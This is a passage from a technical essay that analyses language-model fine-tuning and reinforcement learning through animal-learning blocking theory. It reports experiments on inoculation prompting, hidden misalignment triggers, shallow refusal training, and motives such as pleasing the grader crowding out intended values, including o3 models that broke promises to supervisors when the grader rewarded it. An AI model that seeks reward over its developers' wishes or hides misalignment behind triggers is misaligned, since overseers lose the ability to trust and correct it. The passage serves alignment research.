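| Correct advice | None | 4.0% |
| No fine-tuning | None | 3.7% |

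By this test, the malicious prompt worked perfectly, but the results for medical advice were different. The researcher had a language model score answers to new medical questions, from 0 to 1, by how closely they resembled the bad advice in the training data.

| System prompt during training | Score with no prompt | Score with the training prompt restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.765 | Not applicable |
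| Malicious prompt | 0.048 | 0.787 |
| Neutral facts | 0.473 | 0.772 |
| Paraphrases | 0.292 | 0.762 |

Without its prompt, the model inoculated with the malicious prompt gave medical advice about as good as the untrained model's, but with the prompt its advice was as bad as that of the model trained without protection. The malicious prompt may have caused some of this difference itself, since it probably pushes any model towards bad advice. A fact about mosquitoes should not have that effect, yet the model inoculated with one gave almost equally bad advice when its prompt was present. The models had therefore learned to give bad advice and tied it, wholly or partly, to their prompts.

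The broader misalignment was different. On a standard set of eight questions, restoring the malicious prompt raised the inoculated model's misaligned answers from 0 to 36.8 percent, but the untrained model gave 39.7 percent under the same prompt. In the notation above, s accounts for the whole rise, and this test finds no sign of c. The prompt already produced general malice, so training added no more of it, as blocking predicts. The prompt could not have predicted the particular medical errors nearly as well, and the model learned those.

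The neutral prompt was worse in this respect. It raised misalignment from 0.4 to 22.6 percent in the model trained with it, but the untrained model gave only 0.2 percent under the same prompt. The opposite statement, that Iceland has many mosquitoes everywhere, worked equally well. So did facts that the model had never seen in training:

| New system prompt | Model trained with neutral facts | Untrained model |
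|---|---|---|
| "The Sahara desert was once entirely green." | 23.8% | 0% |
| "Venus rotates in the opposite direction." | 21.6% | 0% |
| "Water expands slightly when it freezes solid." | 23.3% | 0% |
| "A standard piano has eighty-eight keys." | 17.3% | 0% |
| A longer statement about continental drift | 24.5% | 0% |
| "Respond using complete sentences only." | 0.3% | 0% |

The model may have tied misalignment to statements of fact in general, although a single instruction is weak evidence that other kinds of prompt are safe. Real system prompts often contain facts, such as the date or a product description, and could trigger misalignment by accident. In the model inoculated with the malicious prompt, the first two facts in the table produced almost no misalignment, and neither did a prompt with the opposite meaning. In GPT-4.1, by contrast, harmless prompts did trigger misalignment, and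 the researcher tried far too few prompts on the inoculated model to rule out similar triggers there.

The researcher subtracted the untrained model's average activations at one layer from those of the model trained on bad advice without a prompt. Removing the resulting direction from the trained model's activations cut its misaligned answers from 24.9 to 3.9 percent. Removing a random direction cut them only to 21.1 percent, so the first direction was related to misalignment. The researcher then measured how far each inoculated model had moved along that direction, and subtracted the prompt's effect on a comparison model.

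With no prompt, all three inoculated models moved less along the direction than the model trained on correct advice. Restoring their training prompts moved them to about halfway between that model and the misaligned one, so much of the change was still available. But the direction is a poor measure of misalignment alone, because the model trained on correct advice had also moved 61 percent of the way from the untrained model to the misaligned one. Some of what returned with the prompts may have been medical knowledge or a style of answering.

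These results come from one medium-sized model, one dataset and one very small type of adapter. Qwen inserts a default system prompt when the user supplies none, so the tests described as having no prompt did have one. The researcher registered the comparison with the untrained model in advance, but added the tests with new facts and the activation measurements with restored prompts after seeing earlier results. A model with stronger safety training might refuse to act on the malicious prompt, which would lower its s, and the same inoculation might then leave a new trigger.

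### The missing contrast

Standard inoculation allows these outcomes because every training example contains the prompt, so the data never show what the model should do without it. In the notation above, fitting the data fixes only the sum s + g + c. If the full trait has a strength of 1 and an irrelevant prompt elicits none of it, then g = 1 with c = 0 and g = 0 with c = 1 both fit perfectly.

Under the delta rule, if g and c start at zero and learn at equal rates, each ends at 0.5. Removing the prompt then removes half of the trait. This is overshadowing, with the prompt as one of the cues. A malicious prompt can block an unwanted trait that it fully predicts, but it will also overshadow a wanted trait that it doesn't predict. This would explain why inoculation often weakens wanted traits too. A neutral sentence may usually be a weaker cue than this calculation assumes, since it left nearly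 all of the trait intact in the experiments by Grant and colleagues.

The calculation also suggests why varied prompts give less protection. Suppose training alternates among n irrelevant prompts, each with its own c. Every example changes g, but only one in n changes any particular c, so g ends at n/(n + 1). That is 0.5 with one prompt, 0.75 with three and 0.91 with ten. Training on a real prompt would also affect others with similar meanings, so these numbers indicate only the direction of the effect, which is that varying the wording makes both wanted and unwanted traits generalise more.

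Dymkiewicz and colleagues argue that this missing contrast causes both the unexpected triggers and the loss of wanted traits. Their method of repeating a few clean examples under other prompts, which they call stratified inoculation prompting, supplies the contrast. The clean examples require g to be 1 for the wanted trait and 0 for the unwanted one. They receive four kinds of prompt in equal shares:

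- ordinary ones, such as "Be helpful";
- unrelated facts;
- requests for the opposite behaviour, such as careful financial guidance;
- instructions to disobey the inoculation prompt, which they quote in full.

Varying the prompts matters because a model could also tie good behaviour to one particular prompt. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave all the clean examples the same ordinary prompt, the wanted trait recovered, but varied prompts did more to keep the unwanted one from appearing when no prompt asked for it. In their experiment with poetic style, this problem was worse with the single prompt than with standard inoculation.

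The full method reduced unrequested bad behaviour even on kinds of prompt that were kept out of training. It also produced less emergent misalignment than standard inoculation in all three experiments on harmful advice. Repeating the clean examples helped even when they made up only 1 percent of the distinct data. Still, across all the prompts that did not request the unwanted trait, the trait appeared more often than in models trained only on clean data.

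Stratified inoculation deliberately leaves the inoculation prompt as a trigger. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this trigger by making up to half of the answers paired with the prompt clean. The unwanted trait then fell roughly in proportion to the share of answers that were still bad. They also made the trait depend on a password, which a developer could delete from users' requests. But in some experiments, the password brought back part of the trait even without the inoculation prompt.

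*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English prompt with a newly trained token and leaves that token out of the deployed model, so that no user can type it. The method allows conditionalization but is meant to make the trigger unavailable. Its safety depends on ordinary text not producing an internal state similar to the one the token produces, and many of the other triggers seem to work by producing such a similar state.

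### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The most direct test restores the training context and compares the model with an untrained one in the same context. If the trained model behaves worse, that is evidence of hidden learning. The comparison should also include prompts that resemble the training prompt, because some prompts that share only a few words with it, or mean the opposite, can also trigger the behaviour. A developer could choose these prompts by how similar their activations are to those of the training prompt. The test works poorly when the prompt alone makes the untrained model misbehave nearly all the time, because the trained model can then hardly behave worse.

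Internal probes can help when behaviour is ambiguous, but they need a control trained on harmless data about the same subject. Without the model trained on correct advice, much of the effect of medical training in the August experiment would have looked like misalignment. The researcher also planned to measure how strongly each model had to be steered before it became misaligned, on the theory that a model with hidden misalignment would need less steering. The answers became incoherent before the steering was strong enough to test this.

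A third test measures the speed of relearning, and is the closest to the one that revealed a little learning in Kamin's blocked rats. An experimenter would train three models on the same few bad examples, without the inoculation prompt: the inoculated model, an untrained model, and a model trained on harmless answers about the same subject. If the inoculated model learned the behaviour faster than both of the others, some of its earlier learning probably survived. Equal speeds would be weaker evidence that none survived, because a few examples might not activate what the model had learned to associate with that prompt.

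## How blocking can leave safety training incomplete

Blocking can keep a model from learning good behaviour as easily as bad. If something already makes the model refuse a dangerous request during training, the loss is low from the start, so the rest of the model learns little about refusing. The training still looks successful to the developer. The cause of the blocking may be the opening words of the refusal, a safety instruction in the prompt, or a motive that happens to produce the right answers, such as pleasing the grader.

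### Refusals after the first few words

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model, which has had no safety training, to answer a dangerous request with "I can't help with that." The table gives made-up but plausible probabilities for each token of the refusal, given the request and the tokens before it.

| Correct next token | Probability before training | Size of the residual | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
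| I | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| can't | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.00 |
| help | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| that | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The first two tokens account for 86 percent of the loss. A base model has been trained on many sentences that begin "I can't", so it can finish this one without any safety training. Fine-tuning therefore mostly teaches it to begin the refusal.

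In Kamin's terms, the refusal's opening words are the noise and the dangerous request is the light. The developer wants the request to make every token of the refusal more likely. But the later tokens always follow the opening words, which already predict them. This is blocking rather than saturation, because the base model would be much less likely to produce the rest of the refusal after a different opening.

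In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that safety fine-tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's responses, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment. If anything gets a response past its opening without a refusal, the later tokens offer little protection. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical explanation. Their main assumption is that, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model is nearly certain of every token in the training response:

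p(yₜ₊₁ | x, y₁…yₜ) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

where x is the request and y₁…yₜ is the response so far. They prove that, after t_c, the gradient of the model's next-token probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. With ε at 0.01 this is 0.14C, and with ε at 0.0001 it is 0.014C. The result covers ordinary fine-tuning and also direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour a refusal over a harmful answer.

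That describes the first step of training. To extend it to a whole run, Lyu and colleagues assume limits on the size and curvature of the gradients, and a learning rate that gets smaller as the number of steps grows. Under these conditions, the model's later tokens stay close to the base model's. The learning-rate condition limits how far the weights can move in total, so the theorem does not cover training that goes on indefinitely, and under cross-entropy a small residual delays learning without preventing it.

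Lyu and colleagues also tested the main assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. They call this evidence for a "soft" version of the assumption, because ordinary language usually allows several wordings. This result is far from the strict version. When ε is 0.5, the bound is just C, which limits nothing, and a hundred later tokens with residuals of 0.5 could together outweigh the first two.

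The explanation may still hold despite this problem, because a token can be hard to predict even when the model has nothing left to learn from it. If half of the refusals continue with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5, the residuals cancel over the dataset. The explanation therefore depends on whether the base model's probabilities match the frequencies in the refusals, which the average probability of the correct token doesn't measure.

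To remedy this, Lyu and colleagues propose training on responses that have already become harmful, with a refusal as the target from that point on. The preceding text no longer predicts a refusal, so the residual is large again wherever in the response the refusal begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat learned to return to refusing late in a response much more reliably this way than from ordinary refusal training. This is fairly close to Kamin's comparison, since the refusals are the same and only the text before them differs. However, the models had also practised the kind of recovery being tested, so any account of learning would predict some of the improvement.

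### Predictability or position?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, explain shallow alignment differently. They argue that the training signal is weaker for tokens later in the sequence. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that process them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while the signal for later tokens passes through longer chains of context.

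The two explanations make different predictions about a late token that the base model doesn't expect. Suppose every refusal in the training data ended with an unusual sentence naming a particular helpline. The model should learn the name quickly if predictability matters, because the name's residual is large, but slowly if position matters. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token's loss equally, which makes a pure effect of position less likely, but the helpline experiment would be easy to run and would give stronger evidence than this argument.

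Bach and colleagues looked for places where safety training is incomplete by finding "base-favoured tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 at the first few positions and 35 from the fifteenth position on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

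These counts are weak evidence of incomplete learning. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so safety training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely, and those others are base-favoured by definition. Even perfect safety training would leave some base-favoured tokens. The counts were also highest at the early positions, where training had changed the model most. Bach and colleagues attribute this to contention between the two models at early positions and a lack of gradient at later ones, so they interpret the same measurement in two opposite ways. They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the instruction-trained version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may be unrelated to safety.

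They provide better evidence by showing that the overall divergence between the two models' predictions fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later on, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' findings.

The remedy has two parts. The first trains the model to imitate a "teacher" whose logits exaggerate the effect of safety training:

teacher = 1.2 × safety-trained − 0.2 × base

If safety training has raised a token's logit from 1 to 3, the teacher gives it 3.4. But if training has left a token's logit unchanged, the teacher also leaves it unchanged, so imitation alone can't supply what was never learned. The second part of the method penalises the squared logits of the tokens that the base model favours most in harmful contexts. This resembles spectral decoupling, the penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues used against gradient starvation, except that it applies only to chosen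 tokens. Bach and colleagues report that the full method made Llama and Qwen models considerably more robust without much loss of general ability. This result doesn't show which explanation is right, because a penalty at late positions should help regardless of what caused the weak signal there.

### Safety instructions in the training prompt

Developers often get good training examples by adding an instruction such as "Refuse requests that could cause serious harm" to the prompt and collecting the model's responses. They then have to decide whether to keep the instruction during fine-tuning.

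Suppose the model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests with the instruction and 30 percent without it. The developer then trains the model on responses the model wrote with the instruction. The average residual for refusing depends on whether the training prompts also include the instruction.

| Prompt during training | Refusals before training | Refusals in the training data | Average residual |
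|---|---|---|---|
| The safety instruction | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| No instruction | 30% | 95% | 0.65 |
| An instruction to comply with everything | 10% | 95% | 0.85 |

When the instruction is in the prompt, the model learns nothing on average from the responses, about refusing or anything else, because it wrote them under the same prompt and already predicts them as well as it can. Filtering the responses changes this only a little. If the developer discards every response that isn't a refusal, the residual is 0.05 with the instruction and 0.70 without it.

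Context distillation avoids the problem by removing the instruction before training. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), at Anthropic, introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wrote a long prompt C containing example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then trained the model's weights θ to minimise

KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

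where p₀ is the original model, X is the text that follows, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The original model sees the prompt and the trained one does not, so the weights have to account for the whole difference that the prompt makes. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used the same principle for *Llama 2*. They generated answers under a safety instruction, deleted the instruction, and fine-tuned on the answers that a safety grader preferred to the originals.

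Deliberative alignment applies it to models that reason before they answer. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, described these steps in *Deliberative Alignment*:

1. Give a model a request together with the relevant safety policy, and have it write out reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
2. Have a second model, which also sees the policy, filter out poor examples.
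3. Delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune on the request, the reasoning and the answer.

Reinforcement learning follows, with a grader that can see the policy. If the policy had stayed in the prompt during the third step, the model could have copied its wording into the reasoning. Because the policy was removed, its wording is hard to predict, so the residual is large on those tokens and the weights have to store the policy. But once the reasoning has concluded that the policy forbids a request, a refusal is easy to predict, and the model should learn little from the refusal's tokens. The reasoning could therefore block learning about the answer, much as the opening words of a refusal block learning about the rest. Such a model would probably depend on its reasoning to behave well, which is also what its developers want.

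Askell and colleagues found that the distilled models kept most of the prompt's benefit, which shows that the weights can learn what a prompt used to supply. Showing blocking would also require training on the same responses with the prompt left in, then testing without it. Grant and colleagues' optimism experiment comes close, and optimism is at least a wanted trait. Training prompts that asked for optimism removed nearly the whole gain. However, optimism was already common in the model, and a safety behaviour that starts out rare would leave more to learn even with the instruction in place.

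Recontextualization goes further than context distillation by swapping in a bad instruction, as in the last row of the table. This gives the largest residual and teaches the model to behave well even when prompted to do the opposite. However, the model may also learn to disregard legitimate instructions.

The best argument for keeping safety instructions in the prompt during training is that they will also be there in deployment. If every deployed copy of the model has the same instruction, the weights don't need to encode what it supplies. This is reasonable for a single product, but much less so for a model that other companies build on with their own system prompts. The instruction can also help reinforcement learning get started. If the model behaves well in only 1 percent of its responses without the instruction, a group of eight responses will contain no good response to reward 92 percent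 of the time. A developer could start with the instruction and remove it once good behaviour is common enough.

### Responses that all score the same

Reinforcement learning can lose its training signal even without an instruction. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, the model writes several responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation.

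| Scores of four responses | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Suppose the first group consists of four refusals. The model might refuse once out of concern about the harm, once because it expects graders to punish compliance, once out of a habit of refusing anything that mentions chemicals, and once because it misread the request. All four refusals score 1, so the scores contribute nothing to the update and don't strengthen or weaken any of these reasons. The same would happen if a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was in training.

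Such groups become common as a model improves. The table shows how often all eight responses in a group would score the same if each independently scored either 1 or 0.

| Share of responses that score 1 | Groups with equal scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Developers usually avoid spending computation on such groups. *OriGent* (2026), a project to train agents for hardware engineering, screened 8,199 candidate tasks by having a Qwen model attempt each one four times. It kept 2,163 tasks, all of which the model had solved at most twice, and trained on groups with mixed outcomes. This is sensible for engineering skill, but with safety tasks the same filter would drop every situation in which the model already behaves well, including those in which it does so for a bad reason.

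Dividing by the standard deviation limits the problem. In the third group of the first table, the scores differ by only a few hundredths, yet the advantages are as large as they would be if the scores ran from 0 to 1. Adam has a similar effect on small gradients, as an earlier section explained. A rare failure also gets a strong correction. If seven responses out of eight are good, the bad one has an advantage of −2.65. So a grader that gives fine-grained scores, or takes into account the reasoning behind a response, can maintain the training signal for a long time. The signal disappears only when the grader gives every response the same score.

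An empty signal is also harmless in the case of saturation, where the model already behaves well for the right reason. But the scores are the same when the model behaves well for a wrong reason, so telling the two cases apart requires a situation in which the reasons lead to different behaviour.

### Which motive gets the credit

When reinforcement learning rewards a response, both the response and whatever led to it become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small simulated learner and the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The reward depended only on the quality of the learner's actions. A trait that played no part in the reward still became more common if it was positively correlated with quality, and less common if it was negatively correlated. The trait couldn't change if no action displayed it.

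Could a motive such as pleasing the grader take the credit that honesty or concern for users would otherwise have received? *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a formula that helps to answer this. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the responses and has an average advantage of Ā, each batch of training changes its log-weight (the logit that determines how common it is) by

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

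where κη is a learning constant. Common behaviours therefore gain faster than rare ones with the same advantage. In the report's own experiments, a prediction from the starting frequency and the advantage together was more accurate than one from the starting frequency alone.

In this example, a model either acts from one of two motives, both of which always earn full reward, or fails the task. The results below come from applying the formula until only 1 percent of responses fail.

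| Starting shares: pleasing the grader / intended values / failure | Final shares |
|---|---|
| 45% / 5% / 50% | 98% / 1% / 1% |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | 49.5% / 49.5% / 1% |
| 0% / 5% / 95% | 0% / 99% / 1% |

In the last row, the control, the intended values have no competitor and grow from 5 percent of responses to 99 percent. In the first row they start at the same 5 percent and fall to about 1 percent, even though every response they produce is perfect. Pleasing the grader had already removed the failures, and with them the differences in score that the intended values needed to grow. The middle row resembles overshadowing.

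This calculation treats motives as separate, but a real model may act from several at once, and strengthening one may strengthen another that uses the same weights. The result also depends on which motive starts ahead. If the intended values had started at 45 percent, they would have crowded out the motive to please the grader. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies this dependence, and one of its main ideas is that the rich get richer. It focuses on the properties a model has before heavy reinforcement learning begins, when it would be easiest to decide which motive is ahead.

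Pleasing the grader may have an advantage over narrower motives because it works on almost every task. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work across many of them, such as seeking reward.

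The delta rule may explain this, as it did for varied prompts. Every example can strengthen a general motive, while only examples of one kind of task can strengthen a motive tied to that kind, so variety gives the general motive a larger share of the strength. But honesty is also a general motive, so variety should favour reward-seeking over honesty only if honesty sometimes scores worse or is harder for the model to apply to unfamiliar tasks.

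### Measuring reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward-seeking grows as a large model is trained. It used copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run for capabilities, with no safety training.

A model that does what its grader rewards and one that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader and developers agree. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents because the models might have recognised a test if a prompt had stated the grader's preferences.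 The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Both sets of documents also made the early model break fewer promises than it had before, perhaps by making honesty more salient. Comparing opposite sets reduces this problem because both discuss honesty.

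A larger experiment tested style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 coding evaluations. As training progressed, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences when these conflicted with the preferences of users or the developer, or with an invented European law. When the documents instead described a conflict between two of the other authorities, the results changed comparatively little over training. This is evidence that the later models had not just become better at learning from documents. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

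Højmark and colleagues argue that reward-seeking may be hard to remove, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well, leaving nothing for training to penalise. Adding more varied situations would not help if the model predicts the grader correctly in those too. They also describe something close to blocking, in which training a reward-seeking model against a particular misdeed may change only its predictions about what graders reward in that setting. The new predictions would then account for the new scores, leaving no training pressure to change the underlying preference for reward. As early support, they cite a finding by Bronson Schoen and colleagues that alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

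Neither the o3 results nor the framework by van der Weij and colleagues by itself tests blocking. The framework explains which traits training makes more common, but an increase in one trait does not show that it kept another from being learned. Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, but not whether the model learned less honesty as a result. The run also included no safety training, so there may have been little honesty training for blocking to interfere with.

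A test in Kamin's style would start with two copies of a model. One would first learn to produce what graders reward, as the test-cheating version of gpt-oss-120b already has, and the other would get an equal amount of training on something unrelated. Both would then go through the same safety training until they scored equally well. The experimenter would then compare them in situations where nothing suggested a grader was present. If the first copy behaved worse there, and had not already done so before the safety training, its reward-seeking would have blocked some of that training.

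It is also unclear how common reward-seeking is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. Its training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, which would fit the predictions about variety. Alternatively, the effect may depend on details of o3's training that nobody outside OpenAI can examine.

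Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that would earn a model equally high scores in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason they might not is inoculation prompting, in which the prompt says that cheating is acceptable in this task. If a grader rewards cheating and the prompt forbids it, a model that wants to please the grader will outscore one that follows its instructions. If the prompt allows cheating, both models can earn full reward, and training no longer favours the one that wants to please the grader.

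## Whether earlier safety training blocks later harmful learning

Earlier safety training is unlikely to block later harmful learning, because a habit blocks new learning only if it already predicts the new data. After safety training, a model assigns a high probability to a refusal when it receives a dangerous request. If the later training data contain a harmful answer instead, the model's error is larger than it would have been without the safety training.

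### Harmful examples surprise a safe model more

Suppose a model can either refuse a dangerous request or give the harmful answer that appears in its new training data. A base model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.2, and a safety-trained model gives it 0.01. The table uses cross-entropy loss, plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 1.

| | Base model | Safe model |
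|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful answer | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Size of the first residual | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Loss | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| Steps until the probability reaches 0.5 | 22 | 56 |
| Steps until the probability reaches 0.9 | 123 | 157 |

The safe model's first gradient is 24 percent larger. It takes longer to learn the harmful answer only because it starts with a lower probability of giving it, and the delay is 34 steps whatever target probability we choose. Blocking is a much stronger effect than this, since it made B's first gradient 28 times smaller in the earlier cross-entropy example.

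The first training step raises the harmful answer's probability by 1.3 percentage points in the base model and by only 0.1 in the safe model, even though the safe model's gradient is larger. This is because a given change in the logit has little effect on a probability near zero. The resulting delay can look like resistance to harmful training.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule makes the same prediction for animals. If cue A already predicts the absence of shock, with a strength of −1, and A and B are then presented together before a shock of strength 1, the prediction error starts at 2. B ends with a strength of 1, twice what it would reach if it were trained with an untrained cue instead of A. Psychologists call this superconditioning.

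A delay is still useful if the model finishes learning its task first. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, and that stopping at 75 to 87 percent of task progress kept some models from becoming misaligned. But developers may not be able to avoid misalignment just by changing the learning-rate schedule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment usually grew as the loss on the narrow training data fell, and that none of the several schedules tested produced a clearly better-behaved model at a similar loss.

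A safe starting point should help more in reinforcement learning, because a safe model rarely produces harmful answers to reinforce. This protection does not require blocking. If only harmful answers earn a reward, the earlier formula p(1 − p) gives an expected push of 0.16 for the base model and 0.0099 for the safe one. A group of eight responses contains at least one harmful answer 83 percent of the time for the base model and 8 percent of the time for the safe model.

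Experiments at OpenAI fit this difference. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on incorrect advice in several subjects. One was safety-trained, and the other was a "helpful-only" version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Both became misaligned to a similar degree. When the team instead used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for incorrect answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own responses, as it does in reinforcement learning.

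Slow learning can't be the whole explanation, because nearly all the models eventually earned the maximum reward. The safety-trained model may have found less malicious wrong answers, which training would then have reinforced. The fine-tuning result is also a limited test of safety training, because the helpful-only GPT-4o was already a fairly well-behaved assistant, with a misalignment score of 7 percent. Both versions may therefore have shared much of the same disposition.

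### Data that fit more than one motive

Earlier safety training might still block harmful learning when the safe disposition predicts the new data. That disposition should predict most harmless data, because a well-behaved assistant would write much the same answers. It could also predict ambiguous data. A villain's speech, for example, could come from a malicious assistant or from one writing fiction at the user's request. If the model already predicts that assistants follow such requests, it can predict the speech without becoming more malicious. Nobody has tested this hypothesis with Kamin's full design.

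Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Midtraining happens between a model's pretraining and its fine-tuning. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about fictional dispatchers who choose ships for trade routes. In one version of the documents the dispatchers follow a charter of rules, and in the other they maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both resulting models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice.

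When the two motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the profit model chose profit 92 percent of the time. The same fine-tuning data had therefore supported whichever motive each model had learned first. But replacing just 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut charter-following from 90 to 13 percent in the charter model and profit-seeking from 92 to 46 percent in the profit model.

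A few surprising examples can account for most of the error, as with the rare exceptions in Kirichenko and colleagues' images. If the charter model's error were 0.01 on each ambiguous example and 0.9 on each conflicting one, the conflicting examples would account for about 65 percent of the total error, though they make up only 2 percent of the examples.

These results don't show that the charter blocked learning about profit. The charter model may also have learned to favor profit, but to give it less weight than the rules. A test of profit alone would compare the charter model with one midtrained on unrelated documents, using choices in which the charter permits every ship and only the price differs.

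The two charter models discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often, although only one had seen conflicting examples. A developer who only asked them about their values would have missed the difference between them.

Midtraining also had a much weaker effect after reinforcement learning. In Gemma-4-26B, charter midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Both motives could earn full reward, so the residual account does not predict this drop. Reinforcement learning may have favored the profit motive because finding the cheapest option is easier than applying seven rules correctly. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose based on profit.

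### Alignment pretraining

Good expectations can also come much earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1 percent of one model's training data was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Given a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, this model chose the misaligned one 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model trained without the documents. After both models had the same safety training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9 and 34 percent, respectively.

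The benefit lasted through further harmless training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the models generally kept their levels of misalignment. This only weakly supports the hypothesis about harmless data, because the less aligned models kept their levels too, and the questions and code may have contained little that could change any model's values.

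After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, every model showed emergent misalignment, and no pretraining mixture consistently reduced it. We would expect this from the sign of the prediction error, since a model that predicts good advice has more to learn from bad advice. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one pretraining run per mixture, so small differences between mixtures would have been hard to detect.

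*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a study at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, combined this kind of pretraining with inoculation prompting. After harmful fine-tuning, two alignment-pretrained models and an unfiltered one gave misaligned answers 6.6–7.3 percent of the time. A strong inoculation prompt cut this to 0.2–0.3 percent in all three. Unlike an expectation of good behaviour, the prompt predicted the harmful answers in the fine-tuning data.

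The study found no measurable interference between the two methods. But rates under the strong prompt were so close to zero that an additional benefit from pretraining would have been hard to see. Some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at the test, so the models had not merely learned to associate the bad behaviour with the prompt.

Earlier training may work better if it gives the model a way to explain bad behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to midtraining and uses newly learned words. In one comparison, this reduced misalignment after training on risky advice from 49 to 21 percent within that subject, and from 41 to 17 percent outside it. Midtraining on other unsafe behaviour, such as AI systems going rogue, also helped. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better within the subject and about equally well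 outside it.

### Reversal and relearning

If safety training blocked harmful learning, more of it should make a model harder to corrupt. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested this by training small base models on safe answers for different lengths of time, then on unsafe ones. Safety fell rapidly to its original level regardless of how long the first stage had lasted. Misaligned models also became aligned quickly when trained on harmless answers.

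Their theory starts from the same prediction error as blocking. It divides the error into a "driving force", which comes from the training targets, and a "rebound force", which comes from what the model already predicts. In the simplest case, with one token and no sharing between contexts, the rebound force is

−S Σᵢ(pᵢ⁺)² + (1 − S) Σᵢ(pᵢ⁻)²

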